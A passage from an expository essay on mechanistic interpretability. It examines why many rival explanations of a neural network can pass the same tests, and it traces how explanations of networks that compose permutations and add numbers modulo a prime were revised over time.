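The lower cut-off makes the neuron an OR gate and the higher one makes it an AND gate. Each choice leaves its own options for interpreting the next layer, so the number of possible interpretations of the whole network multiplies.

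In the algorithm-first approach, the researchers took only two of the 56 formulas for XOR and tried every way to match their intermediate gates to groups of neurons. They found 159 alignment maps with an IIA of 1, not counting maps that were part of a larger one. Both formulas had maps with this perfect score, so the researchers could not tell from the score which algorithm the network used or where in the network it ran.

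A wrong explanation has few chances to fail on XOR. Apart from some random noise, the task has only four inputs, so there are 16 combinations of base and source, compared with a million in the adding network. The surplus of explanations might therefore disappear in larger networks that perform more complex tasks.

The researchers repeated the count for many networks trained on various logic gates and found that size alone increased the number of explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit-first figures are undercounts because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to keep the search manageable.

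When the network had to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, probably because fewer neurons were available for each one. This is the paper's most encouraging result for people who study language models, which do many things at once. But the decline was clear only up to four gates, and the experiment stopped at six.

The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not enumerate its circuits, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209.

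### Alignment maps that can fit anything

The maps in the XOR experiment assign groups of neurons to variables. Distributed alignment search is more flexible, because it first rotates the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens when the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm that solves a task then has a map with perfect IIA on any network, provided that:

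- the possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as all strings of text can;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, each possible answer has some activations that would produce it;
- the network has enough room to hold the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

For example, H2, the hypothesis that the adding network computes *b* + *c* first, failed because the network answered 12 after a swap for which H2 predicts 15. Now suppose that the layer keeps some trace of all three numbers, so that its activations are different for every input. An unrestricted map can recode these activations as two parts, the value of *b* + *c* and whatever else is needed to recover the input. The researcher swaps the *b* + *c* part and uses the inverse of the map to turn the result back into activations. Because the mixed code need not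 match any real input, the map can be chosen so that its inverse gives activations that make the network answer 15. Doing the same for every base and source gives H2 an IIA of 1. The network has not changed, but H2 now passes because the map performs the computation that H2 attributes to the network.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Language models seem to keep nearly all the information about their input, and the paper proves that a transformer (the standard design for language models) almost certainly does so before training, if one ignores rounding. From these assumptions, the paper proves only that a suitable map exists. Finding one might be impossible in practice, so the researchers also tried to train small invertible networks to serve as maps.

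Non-linear maps succeeded even where the theorem doesn't apply. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, a complex enough map gave an IIA of over 80% on a network with random weights. In the trained network, linear maps worked much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but this difference vanished with non-linear maps. The difference had looked like evidence about where the network keeps its intermediate results.

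The other main task was indirect object identification, a popular test case in which a language model must identify who receives something. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver is the person named first or second. The researchers tested the algorithm on Pythia, a family of open research language models. The two smallest models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, never learn the task, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them. For models with random weights, the alignment was perfect at every size. A 410-million-parameter model began learning the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start of training.

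However, IIA was low when the test sentences used names absent from the map's training data. The map had apparently fitted particular names, and an experimenter who always tests on new names would have noticed this. One algorithm for the object task also stayed near 50% IIA with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the maps still being too simple.

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. On the name task, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy, as one would expect of a faithful test. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they cannot turn it into a formal justification. Growing evidence also suggests that networks represent some features non-linearly, and a linear map could miss those.

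### Spurious pathways

Linear maps have problems of their own, which Sutter and colleagues examine in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a network's activations include a number *g* that records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−1) or a woman (+1), and that no later layer uses *g* to choose the verb. Another number, *n*, does determine the verb, with "is" for negative values and "are" for positive ones. Now consider the linear, invertible map

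$$u = g, \qquad w = n - g .$$

A researcher wants to test whether *u* controls the verb. The base sentence is about one man, so *g* = −1, *n* = −1 and *w* = 0. She replaces *u* with its value from a sentence about one woman, which is +1, and leaves *w* alone. Converting back gives *g* = 1 and *n* = *w* + *u* = 1. The network now predicts "are", as if it used plural verbs for women, although it has no such rule. The map connected a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

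The paper proves that such a linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another direction controls the output. It then reports finding one for gender and verb number in Pythia-1b, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Nobody would propose that rule for English, so this example is harmless. The paper's other main example is more worrying because the hypothesis is sensible. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and one hypothesis, from a published benchmark, is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, setting the carry to zero in 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches with rotations had failed to find such a variable, but searches with the slightly more flexible maps found something that responded strongly in this way.

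The researchers then examined the two dimensions the map had used. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Deleting both dimensions only lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. The researchers could also use the same carry signal to change the answer by amounts other than ten. Models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so the deletion alone isn't conclusive, but together these results make a strong case that the variable was spurious. The model could still have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly.

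### Does the surplus persist in language models?

Nobody can enumerate all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can look for several that do the same job. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. With all other connections switched off, each circuit picked the right name over the other name every time. As the researchers found more good circuits, 20 in all, the set of connections common to all of them kept shrinking. They also found a circuit of only three connections, and when they excluded any one of these from the search, they could still find another good circuit.

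These results are partly due to an easy test, since choosing between two names at random gives 50% accuracy. The search also chooses connections specifically to produce this behaviour, so it might assemble a solution that the full model doesn't use. Deleting the smaller circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289 connections in place, but accuracy falls to 46%, so the two circuits are not simply spare copies of each other. Either the 96 shared connections matter a lot, or the rest of the model interferes once the smaller circuit is gone.

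*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examined more closely whether such circuits work differently. Five Pythia models were given sequences of unrelated words in which the opening words recur, so that the model has to copy the word that followed them the first time. The five test conditions differed only in how often the words appear in ordinary text. A standard program found circuits by removing every connection that made little difference to the output. Three runs for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

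Circuits for rare and common words looked different, but in the largest model nearly all the variation came from rerunning the program. Two circuits from the same condition (rare or common) shared on average 38% of the connections that appeared in either, compared with 37% for two circuits from different conditions.

If the connections found only for rare words were part of a separate mechanism for rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The researchers added such connections to the core shared by all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy. Depending on the model, the gain in other conditions was 81% to 97% of the gain in the condition where the program had found them. Swapping activations between conditions also showed no sign of separate mechanisms. As a check, they trained small networks that used different components for two rules, and the same methods detected the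 difference.

The many circuits for this copying task therefore seem to be partial descriptions of one mechanism. The study compares connections between whole components, so it could miss differences in what happens inside a component or at particular word positions. It also found that a common, more lenient scoring method, which restores every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Researchers who use this method can accept circuits that don't work with only the connections shown.

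Exhaustive search is still possible for a small group of neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons in small language models, using two-step questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz recorded the neurons' activations on the question of who the main character is and copied them into the run on the full question. This often made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar", while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did.

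| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons flip the answer | Smallest subset that flips it | Flipped questions where two non-overlapping subsets each suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

Non-overlapping subsets were common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 questions) and less common when it was confident (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the data, and the study is small. But the pattern makes sense, because almost any intervention will change an answer that the model only slightly prefers. In such cases, finding many sufficient subsets is better evidence that the model was close to changing its answer than that it has many mechanisms.

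In another of Yavuz's experiments, a standard control failed to rule out the wrong explanation that 12 neurons held information about a capital city. Setting these neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right city by 27%, and doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other cities changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same activations for every question, so the model was relying on a roughly constant signal.

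### Two sources of the surplus

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why many explanations can pass the same tests. The evidence may be too weak to choose between them (underspecification), or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour (overdetermination). The paper links underspecification mainly to methods that predict something from activations, and overdetermination mainly to methods that intervene on them.

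The paper also recommends different remedies, narrowing the class of acceptable explanations to deal with underspecification and running more targeted interventions to deal with overdetermination. The cases above don't fit this division neatly. Unrestricted alignment maps are a problem for an interventional method, but the remedy is to restrict the maps. H1 and H3 are rival explanations of a network that may have only one mechanism, but a more targeted swap distinguishes them.

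The distinction still affects what we can conclude when two explanations pass the same tests. If the evidence is underspecified, we may accept a false explanation, whereas in an overdetermined network the accepted explanation can be true but incomplete, because a second mechanism does the same job. Chen and colleagues interpret their GPT-2 circuits as coexisting mechanisms. Makou and colleagues' results suggest that a search program may instead describe the same mechanism differently each time it runs.

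### Are the rivals really different?

The best reply to the large counts relies on this possibility. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By that standard, moving one gate to a neighbouring neuron produces another incompatible explanation. Physicists can describe the same mechanical system with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, and few of them worry about which is true.

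To assess this reply, one needs a definition of when two explanations are the same. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two algorithms are equivalent if every network that one correctly describes is also correctly described by the other. If $I(A)$ is the set of networks that algorithm $A$ describes under the permitted alignment maps, then $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent when

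$$I(A_1) = I(A_2).$$

For approximate equivalence, each network in either set must be within a small distance of some network in the other.

Sun and Toneva interpret the result of Méloux and colleagues this way: if two algorithms both fit one network, the sets of networks they fit overlap but need not be equal. For example, if researchers swap only the whole site, every network that follows H3 also fits H1. But a network that follows H1 doesn't fit H3, because its site has no separate part for *a*. So H1 and H3 are different explanations, even though some networks pass the test for both.

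Sun and Toneva also developed a way to estimate equivalence without knowing the algorithms. The method generates variants of each network that should work the same way, then checks whether the two groups' internal representations can be told apart. A score of 1 means they can't. They tested it on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On indirect object identification, the score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families.

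So only some rival explanations are redescriptions, and researchers can sometimes tell which. But the definition alone isn't enough to tell them apart, because the result depends on which alignment maps are allowed. If every map is allowed, every algorithm for a task describes every network that can perform it, and all the explanations become equivalent. Anyone who uses the definition to dismiss rivals first has to justify their choice of maps.

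### Usefulness and simplicity

One could also accept that the rival explanations differ but deny that the difference matters. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, perhaps they don't need to know whether it is the only one that fits. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and colleagues warned that interventions can activate pathways that are dormant in normal operation, and Wu and colleagues replied that explanations found this way still allow prediction and control.

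This is reasonable when the intended use resembles the tests. But rival explanations that agree on every test so far can disagree elsewhere. H1 and H3 make the same predictions about the whole site but different ones about its parts, so a researcher who wants to edit only *a* needs to know which is right. The alignment maps that worked on familiar names but failed on new ones would have been useless for the new ones. Researchers therefore need to test usefulness over the range of intended uses, and several explanations can pass those tests too.

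Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. In the XOR experiments, this still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity should settle the choice, and ask whether one extra node is a good reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Chen and colleagues' three-connection circuit raises a similar doubt, because it is about as simple as a circuit can be but isn't the essential core of the other circuits.

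Simplicity can also favor the wrong explanation. The simpler hypothesis about the BERT model described earlier was that it stored one relation between two words, but it stored the two words themselves. The simplicity of the alignment map is a better guide, because a complex map can do the computation itself. However, nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a higher IIA justifies.

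Other virtues are more useful because checking for them brings in new evidence. An explanation has wide scope if it holds for inputs that weren't used to find it. Testing on such inputs exposed the maps that had fitted particular names. An explanation is more complete if it accounts for the parts of the network it leaves out. Méloux and colleagues point out that the full theory of causal abstraction requires this, but IIA as researchers now use it does not. They also favor judging an explanation by several criteria at once. These virtues are good reasons to prefer one known explanation to another, but they can't be used to judge an explanation that isn't among the candidates.

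### Known rivals and unformulated ones

Once a search program has listed the 45,543 readings of the XOR network that pass the tests, a researcher can count them, check which are equivalent, and look for an experiment that would distinguish between them. If no such experiment is possible, she can report that the question is open. She can do none of this for a rival explanation that nobody has formulated. Before anyone thought of H3, the adding network would have appeared to have one surviving explanation and no open question.

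Still, the known rivals are evidence about the unformulated ones, because they show how easy the tests are to pass. In the Bayesian example, ignoring the catch-all meant assuming that *L*, the probability of the evidence under it, was zero. The enumerations suggest that this assumption is very poor for circuit error in small networks, and for IIA when the alignment maps are flexible. It looks better when researchers limit the maps, test on new inputs and check that the network needs the parts the explanation identifies.

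The counts are much weaker evidence about the catch-all's prior, which is the chance that the list omitted the true explanation from the start. The true explanation may be among thousands that survive the tests, or it may be missing from a short list from which only one survives. Stanford also would not call most of the XOR readings serious alternatives, since nobody has argued that they are plausible accounts of the network.

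Enumeration is also limited to explanations that its search language can express. The made-up neuron in the table has an activation equal to A + B. A search for logic gates returns both OR and AND as possible descriptions. It cannot return the best description, that the neuron adds its inputs, because a gate's output has only two possible values and the sum has three.

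## Has a tested explanation been displaced by one nobody had formulated?

The neuron that adds its inputs was an invented example. In a real case, researchers would have explained a network and tested their explanation, and a later explanation that nobody had written down at the time would fit the network better. The best-documented case involves small networks that learn to combine permutations. Between February 2023 and October 2024, three teams studied nearly identical networks and gave three different explanations of what the networks compute.

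### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A permutation is a rearrangement of some items. Three items have six permutations, and doing one and then another always gives one of the six. Mathematicians call a collection like this a group. A group has a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the group, one member that changes nothing, and for every member, a member that undoes it. The rule must also satisfy $(xy)z = x(yz)$. $S_n$ is the group of all permutations of *n* items, so $S_3$ has 6 members, $S_5$ has 120 and $S_6$ has 720.

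A representation assigns a matrix to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. For $S_3$, the items can be placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, with item 1 at the lower right, item 2 at the top and item 3 at the lower left. Every permutation is then a rotation or a reflection, which a 2×2 matrix can carry out. A representation is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones, and a finite group has only a limited number of these.

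Another way to organize the six permutations is by where they send item 1. Two leave it in place, and these form a subgroup, a smaller group inside the larger one. Two send it to place 2, and two send it to place 3. These three pairs are the cosets of the subgroup.

| Permutation | Effect on the triangle | Where item 1 goes | Horizontal coordinate of that corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | none | 1 | 1 |
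| Swap 2 and 3 | reflection | 1 | 1 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | reflection | 2 | 0 |
| 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 1 | rotation | 2 | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 3 | reflection | 3 | −1 |
| 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 1 | rotation | 3 | −1 |

The numbers in the last column come from applying a matrix to corner 1 and reading off one coordinate, and they depend only on the coset. If a neuron stored these numbers, one researcher could reasonably take them as evidence that the network uses matrices, and another as evidence that it uses cosets.

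### The matrix account

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons to combine two permutations from $S_5$. Each neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to one that depends on the right, then applies a ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero. The output layer uses the results to score each of the 120 possible answers, and the highest-scoring answer is the network's output.

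They proposed that the network turns the permutations *a* and *b* into their matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ and multiplies these to get $\rho(ab)$. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes *c*. If *c* is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. In the triangle example, the right answer scores 2, three wrong answers score 0 and the other two score −1.

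According to this account, the main $S_5$ network used two representations. The sign representation is the number 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest. The standard representation consists of 4×4 matrices that do for five items what the triangle does for three. Chughtai and colleagues offered four kinds of evidence:

- **Output scores.** The traces for these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and no other representation contributed.
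- **Input and output weights.** Almost all the variance in the numbers stored for the inputs, and 94% of the variance in the output weights, matched combinations of entries from these matrices.
- **Hidden neurons.** The neurons fell into separate groups, with 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign and 2 that never fired. The researchers could also recover the matrix $\rho(ab)$ from the activations almost exactly.
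- **Ablations.** Removing the standard representation's $\rho(ab)$ from the activations raised the network's loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, when random guessing gives about 4.8. Removing the parts that the account treated as noise did no harm and often helped.

Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in two architectures and seven groups, which is more checking than most circuits in language models get. The weak point in their account was that it did not explain in detail how a layer of hidden neurons, each of which adds two numbers, could multiply 4×4 matrices. Only 11.3% of the variance in the 119 standard neurons matched $\rho(ab)$, and 12.1% matched nothing in the account. They suspected that the unmatched 12.1% was a by-product of multiplying with ReLUs, and they treated it as unimportant because removing it did not affect performance.

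### The coset account

Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and came to a different conclusion. They too had noticed that activations concentrated on particular representations. But when they plotted the sums that enter the ReLU, they saw that one neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of a subgroup with 20 members. $S_5$ has only 156 subgroups, so they could compare every neuron with all of them. Across 228 networks, over 99% of neurons showed some concentration on the cosets of a subgroup, and for most of these neurons the concentration was almost perfect.

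In the coset account, a neuron checks whether the answer belongs to a certain coset. In $S_3$, suppose a neuron checks whether the product *xy*, in which *y* acts first, sends item 1 to place 3. This happens only if *y* puts item 1 in the place from which *x* moves an item to place 3. The neuron's left number is the coordinate of that starting place, taken from the last column of the table, and its right number is minus the coordinate of the place where *y* puts item 1. The numbers cancel if the two places are the same, so if they don't cancel, the product is not in the coset.

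A ReLU outputs zero for negative sums, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to catch the cases the first one misses. When either neuron fires, the output layer lowers the score of every answer in the coset relative to the others. $S_5$ has 25 such cosets, one for each combination of an item and a place. Together they are enough to identify any permutation, and the procedure does this without multiplying matrices.

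The coset account explains most of the evidence for the matrix account. A function that is constant on cosets is a combination of matrix entries from a few representations, so the weights should match those representations. Stander and colleagues also proved that the number of cosets two permutations share can correlate with the trace, which would explain the output scores. Ablations remove much the same parts of the network under either account. Stander and colleagues could not find the matrix multiplication itself, except for the sign representation, where it amounts to multiplying 1s and −1s.

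They also reported facts that the matrix account had not predicted. Neurons that respond to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that respond only to related subgroups, such as those that fix item 1 and those that fix item 2, the average was −0.2%.

Stander and colleagues then intervened on 128 networks trained on $S_5$. The left and right numbers encode different cosets, so exchanging the left and right embeddings should ruin the network's performance, and accuracy fell to 1%. Reversing the sign of one embedding should prevent the numbers from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. Reversing both should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. If the network's output depends only on whether a sum is zero, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help. Accuracy stayed at 100%, and the loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to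 less than $10^{-12}$. They wrote that they became confident in the coset account only after these experiments.

### Vectors that a representation permutes

Ten months later, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, found structure in these networks that both earlier teams had missed. The networks had learned small sets of vectors that the matrices permute, just as the 2×2 matrices permute the corners of the triangle. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation of $S_5$, the ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

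Each neuron uses two vectors from the set, *b* and *b′*, and all neurons in the same circuit share a direction *a*. The circuit has a neuron for every pair, and its score for a candidate answer *z* is

$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a - a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\right].$$

For the triangle, let *a* pick out the horizontal coordinate. If *b* is corner 3 and *b′* is corner 1, the expression inside the ReLU is the sum from the coset example. The factor in front of the ReLU is largest when *z* moves *b′* to *b*, so a neuron that fires lowers the scores of exactly those answers. The circuit needs nine neurons. For every *x* and *y*, they give the right answer a score of 2.67, two wrong answers 0.67 each and the other three −1.33 each.

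This circuit never computes the matrix $\rho(xy)$, but the traces from the matrix account would still explain 80% of the variance in its scores. The 84.8% that Chughtai and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that their network multiplied matrices.

The ρ-set account combines the two earlier ones. Wu and colleagues prove that if a neuron's numbers are combinations of entries from one representation and are also constant on cosets, they must come from a ρ-set. But combining the earlier observations would not have revealed how the neurons work together. There is one neuron for every pair of vectors, and all the neurons share a direction. The coset account left open how the neurons work together, because many choices of numbers cancel in the right places, including some that would make a poor network. It also omitted the output layer's bias terms, which turned out to be large.

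The ρ-set account also solved a puzzle that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. Their networks learned the standard representation of $S_5$ much more often than another representation whose matrices are also 4×4. The standard representation needs a much smaller circuit. Its smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors, while the other's has 10, so with one neuron per pair, the circuits need at least 25 and 100 neurons respectively.

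### The same tests on a network without cosets

Wu and colleagues also checked how much Stander's interventions had shown by repeating them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, which means subtracting 53 whenever the sum reaches 53 or more. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the numbers modulo 53 are the whole group and zero alone, so these networks cannot be using the coset algorithm.

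| Intervention | Accuracy on $S_5$ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU by absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

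Every intervention had an effect in the same direction, but some of the reasons have nothing to do with cosets. Exchanging the embeddings usually ruins a network that has learned different numbers for its left and right inputs. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value helps because $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = (t + |t|)/2$. In the ρ-set circuit the *t* terms cancel across neurons, so using $|t|$ roughly doubles the scores, which lowers the loss of a network that already answers correctly.

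The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but passing them did little to support it. In the Bayesian example, this corresponds to a high value of *L*, the probability of the evidence under the catch-all. Stander and colleagues used the interventions to argue against the matrix account, which had not predicted the effect of the absolute value, but they had no network without cosets for comparison. The comparison with Wu and colleagues' networks isn't perfect, since those were trained for less time and noise hurt them much more. The direction of each effect did not distinguish the algorithms, but a prediction about its size might have.

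Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their networks. They trained 100 networks on $S_5$, and 45 did not fit the ρ-set account, either because the neurons didn't share one direction or because some pairs of vectors were missing. They noticed this when they tried to derive accuracy guarantees from the account and failed for many of the networks. All 100 networks fit the regularities that the two earlier teams had reported, so checking those regularities alone could not have distinguished the 45 from the rest. Nobody has yet fully explained those 45 networks.

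More recent work supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that in an idealized version of the task, training almost always drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation. They also proved that the neuron's input and output weights become aligned, much as Wu and colleagues had observed. The proof assumes that the network uses squaring instead of the ReLU and trains on every possible pair of inputs. It does not imply that the vectors form a ρ-set. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), a study of networks that process long sequences of group operations, cites the coset and ρ-set accounts as complementary.

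### Adding on a circle

Modular addition has its own series of explanations, which started slightly earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and found that it places the numbers around a circle, like hours on a clock face. They concluded that it uses trigonometric identities to add the angles of the two inputs, *a* and *b*. For each candidate answer *c*, it then computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is largest when *c* is correct. The network did this at five frequencies, or values of *w*, each of which spaces the numbers differently around the circle.

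The evidence was again strong. These cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. Chughtai and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, generalized this account into the matrix account, treating rotations of the circle as the matrices.

Five months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) described another algorithm that uses the same circle. The paper called the trigonometric procedure the clock and the new one the pizza. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock face, the pairs 2 and 4, 1 and 5, and 7 and 11 all add up to 6, since 18 wraps around to 6. Their midpoints all lie on the line through 3 and 9. Each sum has its own line through the centre, so the network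 can find the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. The method fails for opposite points, because their midpoint is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8 but a different sum. A network can compensate by using several circles with different spacings.

The two algorithms predict different output scores:

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

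Zhong and colleagues tested both formulas on a transformer whose attention weights (which control how much each input contributes) they had held constant. When they isolated each of its main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who knew only the clock might have thought 75% was a fairly good fit. They still thought that a standard transformer, like the one Nanda's team had studied, used the clock. They also saw sharp transitions between the two algorithms as they changed the architecture.

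*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one procedure, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 and 13 have no common factor greater than 1 and 7 × 13 = 91. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders 3 and 10. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number that belongs to both cosets.

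They had expected networks to use the theorem when the modulus has suitable factors. Instead, the networks often used one frequency that fit the factors alongside others that did not, and the neurons for both kinds behaved alike. So they introduced approximate cosets. For addition modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds equally to all numbers that have the same remainder after division by 6. For addition modulo 67, the same frequency no longer repeats exactly, so the neuron responds similarly to numbers that land close together when multiplied by 11 and placed on a circle of 67 points. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and a handful is usually enough to identify it. They proved that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and found the same growth in their trained networks.

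This account covers more networks than the earlier ones, including some with several layers, partly because it doesn't specify how a network computes membership in an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues also don't know why networks with a trainable embedding use only a few frequencies when simpler networks use all of them. They ask whether such networks learn "something significantly different that both we, and prior work, fail to see".

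In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong's team had published, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They analysed all the neurons of one frequency together rather than one at a time. In the layer where the two algorithms should differ, both networks had the disc-shaped arrangement that the pizza account predicts. They found the same similarity in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. They also found a doughnut-shaped arrangement that nobody had described, in networks that receive the two inputs side by side.

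If they are right, the clock was the wrong explanation even for the architecture Nanda's team had proposed it for, and nobody showed this for almost three years. Some caution is needed because the new study used addition modulo 59, not 113, and because Zhong's two networks differed in how strongly their score for the right answer depended on *a* − *b*. On a scale from 0 to 1, where a low value means strong dependence, the pizza network had 0.17 and the clock network 0.85. The two networks can therefore share a representation and still differ in how they use it.

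Two studies from 2024 found components at all frequencies in networks that multiply modulo 113, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. The measurements were correct, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that the researchers had arranged the numbers in an order that hid a simple pattern. The numbers can instead be written as powers of a single number and ordered by exponent, so that multiplying them amounts to adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. The product of 2, the second power, and 6, the third, is therefore the fifth power, which is 5. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons in Nguyen's network responded mainly to a single frequency. When the numbers were ordered by exponent, 496 did.

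### What later work kept

| Account | First posted | What later work kept | What later work changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues: add angles | January 2023 | Circles and a few key frequencies | How the network combines the two points |
| Chughtai and colleagues: multiply matrices | February 2023 | Each neuron uses one representation; the sign circuit | The matrix multiplication |
| Zhong and colleagues: average points | June 2023 | The averaging | The claim that standard transformers use a different algorithm |
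| Stander and colleagues: intersect cosets | December 2023 | Neurons are constant on cosets | How the neurons work together, which the account had left open |

The coset account is a clear example of an unconceived alternative. It explained most of the evidence for the matrix account, and apparently nobody had proposed it when Chughtai and colleagues published. The pizza algorithm is another example, at least for networks with constant attention. The ρ-set account completes the coset account more than it replaces it, because the regularities that Stander's team found are real and follow from it. So "displaced" is too strong a word for some of these changes.

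A scientific realist could cite the third column of the table as support. The patterns that researchers measured directly in the weights and activations have lasted, as Chakravartty's selective realism would predict. But the account of how the network combines its two inputs mostly did change, and that account is the main thing a mechanistic explanation is supposed to provide.

The matrix account had warning signs, such as the unexplained multiplication and the 12% of variance that matched nothing. Chughtai and colleagues had a reason to ignore the remainder, because removing it did not affect performance. But that only shows that the network can do without the remainder, not that the rest works as described. A step that an account leaves unexplained is a sensible place to look for alternatives. However, they also had apparently direct evidence for the multiplication, since they could recover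 the product's matrix and removing it ruined the network's performance. A cautious reader in early 2023 could easily have considered the multiplication well supported.

### How much the cases prove

The replacements arrived at intervals of 5 to 23 months, which is quick compared with the theories of heredity on which Stanford based his induction. This suggests that the field corrects itself well when several teams work on the same small network. Most circuits in language models have had far less attention than modular addition, so the lack of replacements for their explanations is only weak evidence that those explanations are right.

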